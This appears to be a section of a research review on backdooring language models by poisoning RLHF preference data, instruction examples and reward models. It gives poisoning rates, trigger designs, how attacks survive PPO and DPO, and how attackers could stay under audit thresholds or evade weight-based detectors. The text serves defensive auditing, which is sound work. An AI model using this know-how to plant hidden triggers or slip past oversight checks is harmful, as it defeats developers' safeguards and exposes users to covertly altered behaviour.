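A trigger can be an everyday word. In one experiment in *The Alignment Illusion*, poisoning 2% of the preference data made an image reward model favour bald people when the prompt mentioned a CEO. The model preferred the picture with a bald person in 95.3% of test pairs, up from 49.2% before poisoning. A large audit set would probably contain prompts about CEOs, but it would reveal the attack only if some of the pictures for those prompts showed a bald CEO and others did not. Similarly, a text audit needs both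 prompts that contain the trigger and responses that differ in the planted feature.

### How much poisoning survives reinforcement learning

A reversed reward model doesn't always produce a harmful policy. Rando and Tramèr trained policies with their poisoned 7B reward models and tested them on 224 prompts, with and without the trigger. With two exceptions, the backdoor appeared in the policies only when at least 5% of the preference pairs (about 2,100) were poisoned. Poisoning 3% was enough if PPO ran for two epochs instead of one, or if all the poisoned pairs were about murder. In the murder experiment, the backdoor worked poorly on other harmful topics.

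Poisoning that these checks miss can still be strong enough to change the policy. This happened at 5% and 10% poisoning, where the reward models' accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed normal, so an audit without the trigger would not have revealed the attack.

The 5% figure also depends on the training setup, so it is not a general safety limit. Rando and Tramèr reused the reward model's prompts during PPO, including those that contained the trigger. This helped the attack, because a policy can learn to respond to a trigger only if the trigger appears during training. A developer can make such attacks harder by taking the prompts for reinforcement learning from a separate, vetted source.

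Skipping the reward model can make the policy easier to poison. Sanderson and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with direct preference optimisation, which uses no separate reward model, and poisoned 1.5% of the preference data. The trained model complied with 92.8% of harmful requests that contained the trigger.

### When an attacker also poisons the instruction examples

Sanderson and colleagues (2026) showed that testing each stage separately can badly underestimate an attack. They tested four language models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters. They used an ordinary sentence as the trigger and poisoned the instruction examples, the reward model's preference data, or both.

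| Instruction examples | Preference data | Triggered harmful behaviour after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | Clean | Almost none |
| Clean | 5% poisoned | Almost none |
| Poisoned | 5% poisoned | Frequent in the larger models, absent in the smallest |

Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 instruction examples that taught refusal (2%) made the starting models comply with over 90% of triggered harmful requests. PPO with a clean reward model then almost eliminated this behaviour, but it survived in the larger models when the reward model was also poisoned. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples and 5% of the preference pairs was enough. The combined attack failed on the smallest model even with 10% of the preference pairs poisoned.

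A plausible explanation is that the poisoned instruction examples make the policy produce harmful answers after the trigger, and the poisoned reward model then rewards those answers. Without those examples, the policy may rarely produce such answers, so the reward model has few to reward.

These results are hard to fully reconcile with the 2023 experiment. Rando and Tramèr also included poisoned data when they trained their starting models, which fits the idea that both stages contribute. But they state that their attack also works with clean instruction examples, whereas Sanderson and colleagues found almost no effect from poisoning the reward model alone. The studies used different models and PPO settings, either of which could explain the difference.

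Training with a clean reward model can remove a backdoor planted at an earlier stage. A reward model that passed the checks may not do this, because it may still be poisoned with a trigger that the audit set lacked. A poisoned reward model could also look harmless if the developer tests it by training a policy from a clean starting model, so the developer should use the real starting policy. If an alarm leads to a supplier, the developer should also check that supplier's instruction examples, because a single contaminated source could provide both halves of the attack.

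The attack depends on coordination between the two stages. When Sanderson and colleagues used one trigger in the instruction examples and a different one in the preference data, the first had no measurable effect after PPO and the second had almost none. A round of clean direct preference optimisation before PPO also largely suppressed the backdoor from the instruction examples, and PPO with the poisoned reward model did not restore it.

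In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether an answer is correct, so training doesn't need a reward model and there are no preference labels to poison. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) shows that an attacker can still plant a backdoor through the training data. A developer who combines verifiable rewards with a reward model needs to check both sources of reward.

### Attackers who know the checks

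Most of the attacks in this literature were not designed to evade a comparison with a trusted reward model, so the checks may look more effective than they would be against an attacker who expects them. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) describes a similar problem with training data filters, which had done well partly because many attacks were not designed to evade them. It presents three attacks that evade a broad range of these filters.

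The weight-based detector was vulnerable in the same way. In one test, the attacker trained the models with a penalty on the pattern the detector looks for. The detector then failed on all eight models, while the backdoor still worked every time and ordinary accuracy stayed the same. But that attacker controlled training, whereas someone who only contributes preference pairs has much less control and usually doesn't know the base model or the rest of the data.

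*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can give any model a backdoor that nobody can find just by querying it. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends this work to language models. All three checks only query the reward model, so they can't rule out this kind of backdoor. The danger is greatest when a developer downloads a reward model or its base model from someone else. An attacker who can only tamper with preference data is limited to triggers that ordinary training can learn.

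An attacker who doesn't use a trigger has to stay within the alarm thresholds to avoid detection, which limits how strongly they can influence the policy. The table shows the largest bonus for a brand that would, on average, stay below the threshold of 4.3 standard errors from the earlier search through 5,000 names. It assumes that residuals have a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The last column shows how much this bonus would raise the relative likelihood of a response under the ideal PPO policy, with β at 0.05.

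| Audit responses that mention the brand | Largest bonus below the threshold | Increase in relative likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.29 | 320 times |
| 200 | 0.09 | 6.2 times |
| 2,000 | 0.03 | 1.8 times |

With 20 responses, an attacker could stay below the threshold and still have a large effect, even in a real run that falls short of the ideal policy. The checker should therefore collect many examples of content an attacker is likely to promote. More examples help only until ordinary variation between clean retrainings becomes the main source of uncertainty. The limit is also less useful with GRPO, which can amplify a small bonus.

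An attacker can avoid this limit by using a rare trigger, such as a secret word, but ordinary users won't type it, so the backdoor works mainly for people who know it. That is enough for someone who wants to get around a model's safety training, but not for a company that wants the model to recommend its products to everyone. The more often ordinary users would trigger the planted behaviour, the more likely it is to appear in a realistic audit set.

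The developer should keep the prompts, slices and alarm thresholds private so that an attacker has to guess what will pass. The developer should also avoid telling contributors which check rejected their data, because an attacker could gradually work out the thresholds from repeated rejections.

Changing some slices at each release adds further uncertainty. Suppose a developer tests a random 100 of 1,000 narrow topics for each new reward model. A poisoned topic has a 10% chance of being tested at each release, and the chance that it is tested at least once is 52% over seven releases and 90% over 22. Repeated sampling helps only if the poisoned pairs remain in the training data, and several affected policies could reach users before the topic is tested. The random slices should therefore supplement a fixed set that covers the most dangerous topics at every release.

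To have a chance of including an unknown trigger in the audit set, the checker has to vary the prompts at each release, with new tones, dialects, spellings and added phrases. Keeping the prompts secret doesn't help with this. Varying them gives a reasonable chance of activating a backdoor that responds to a broad style, but almost no chance of including a trigger that is an arbitrary string.
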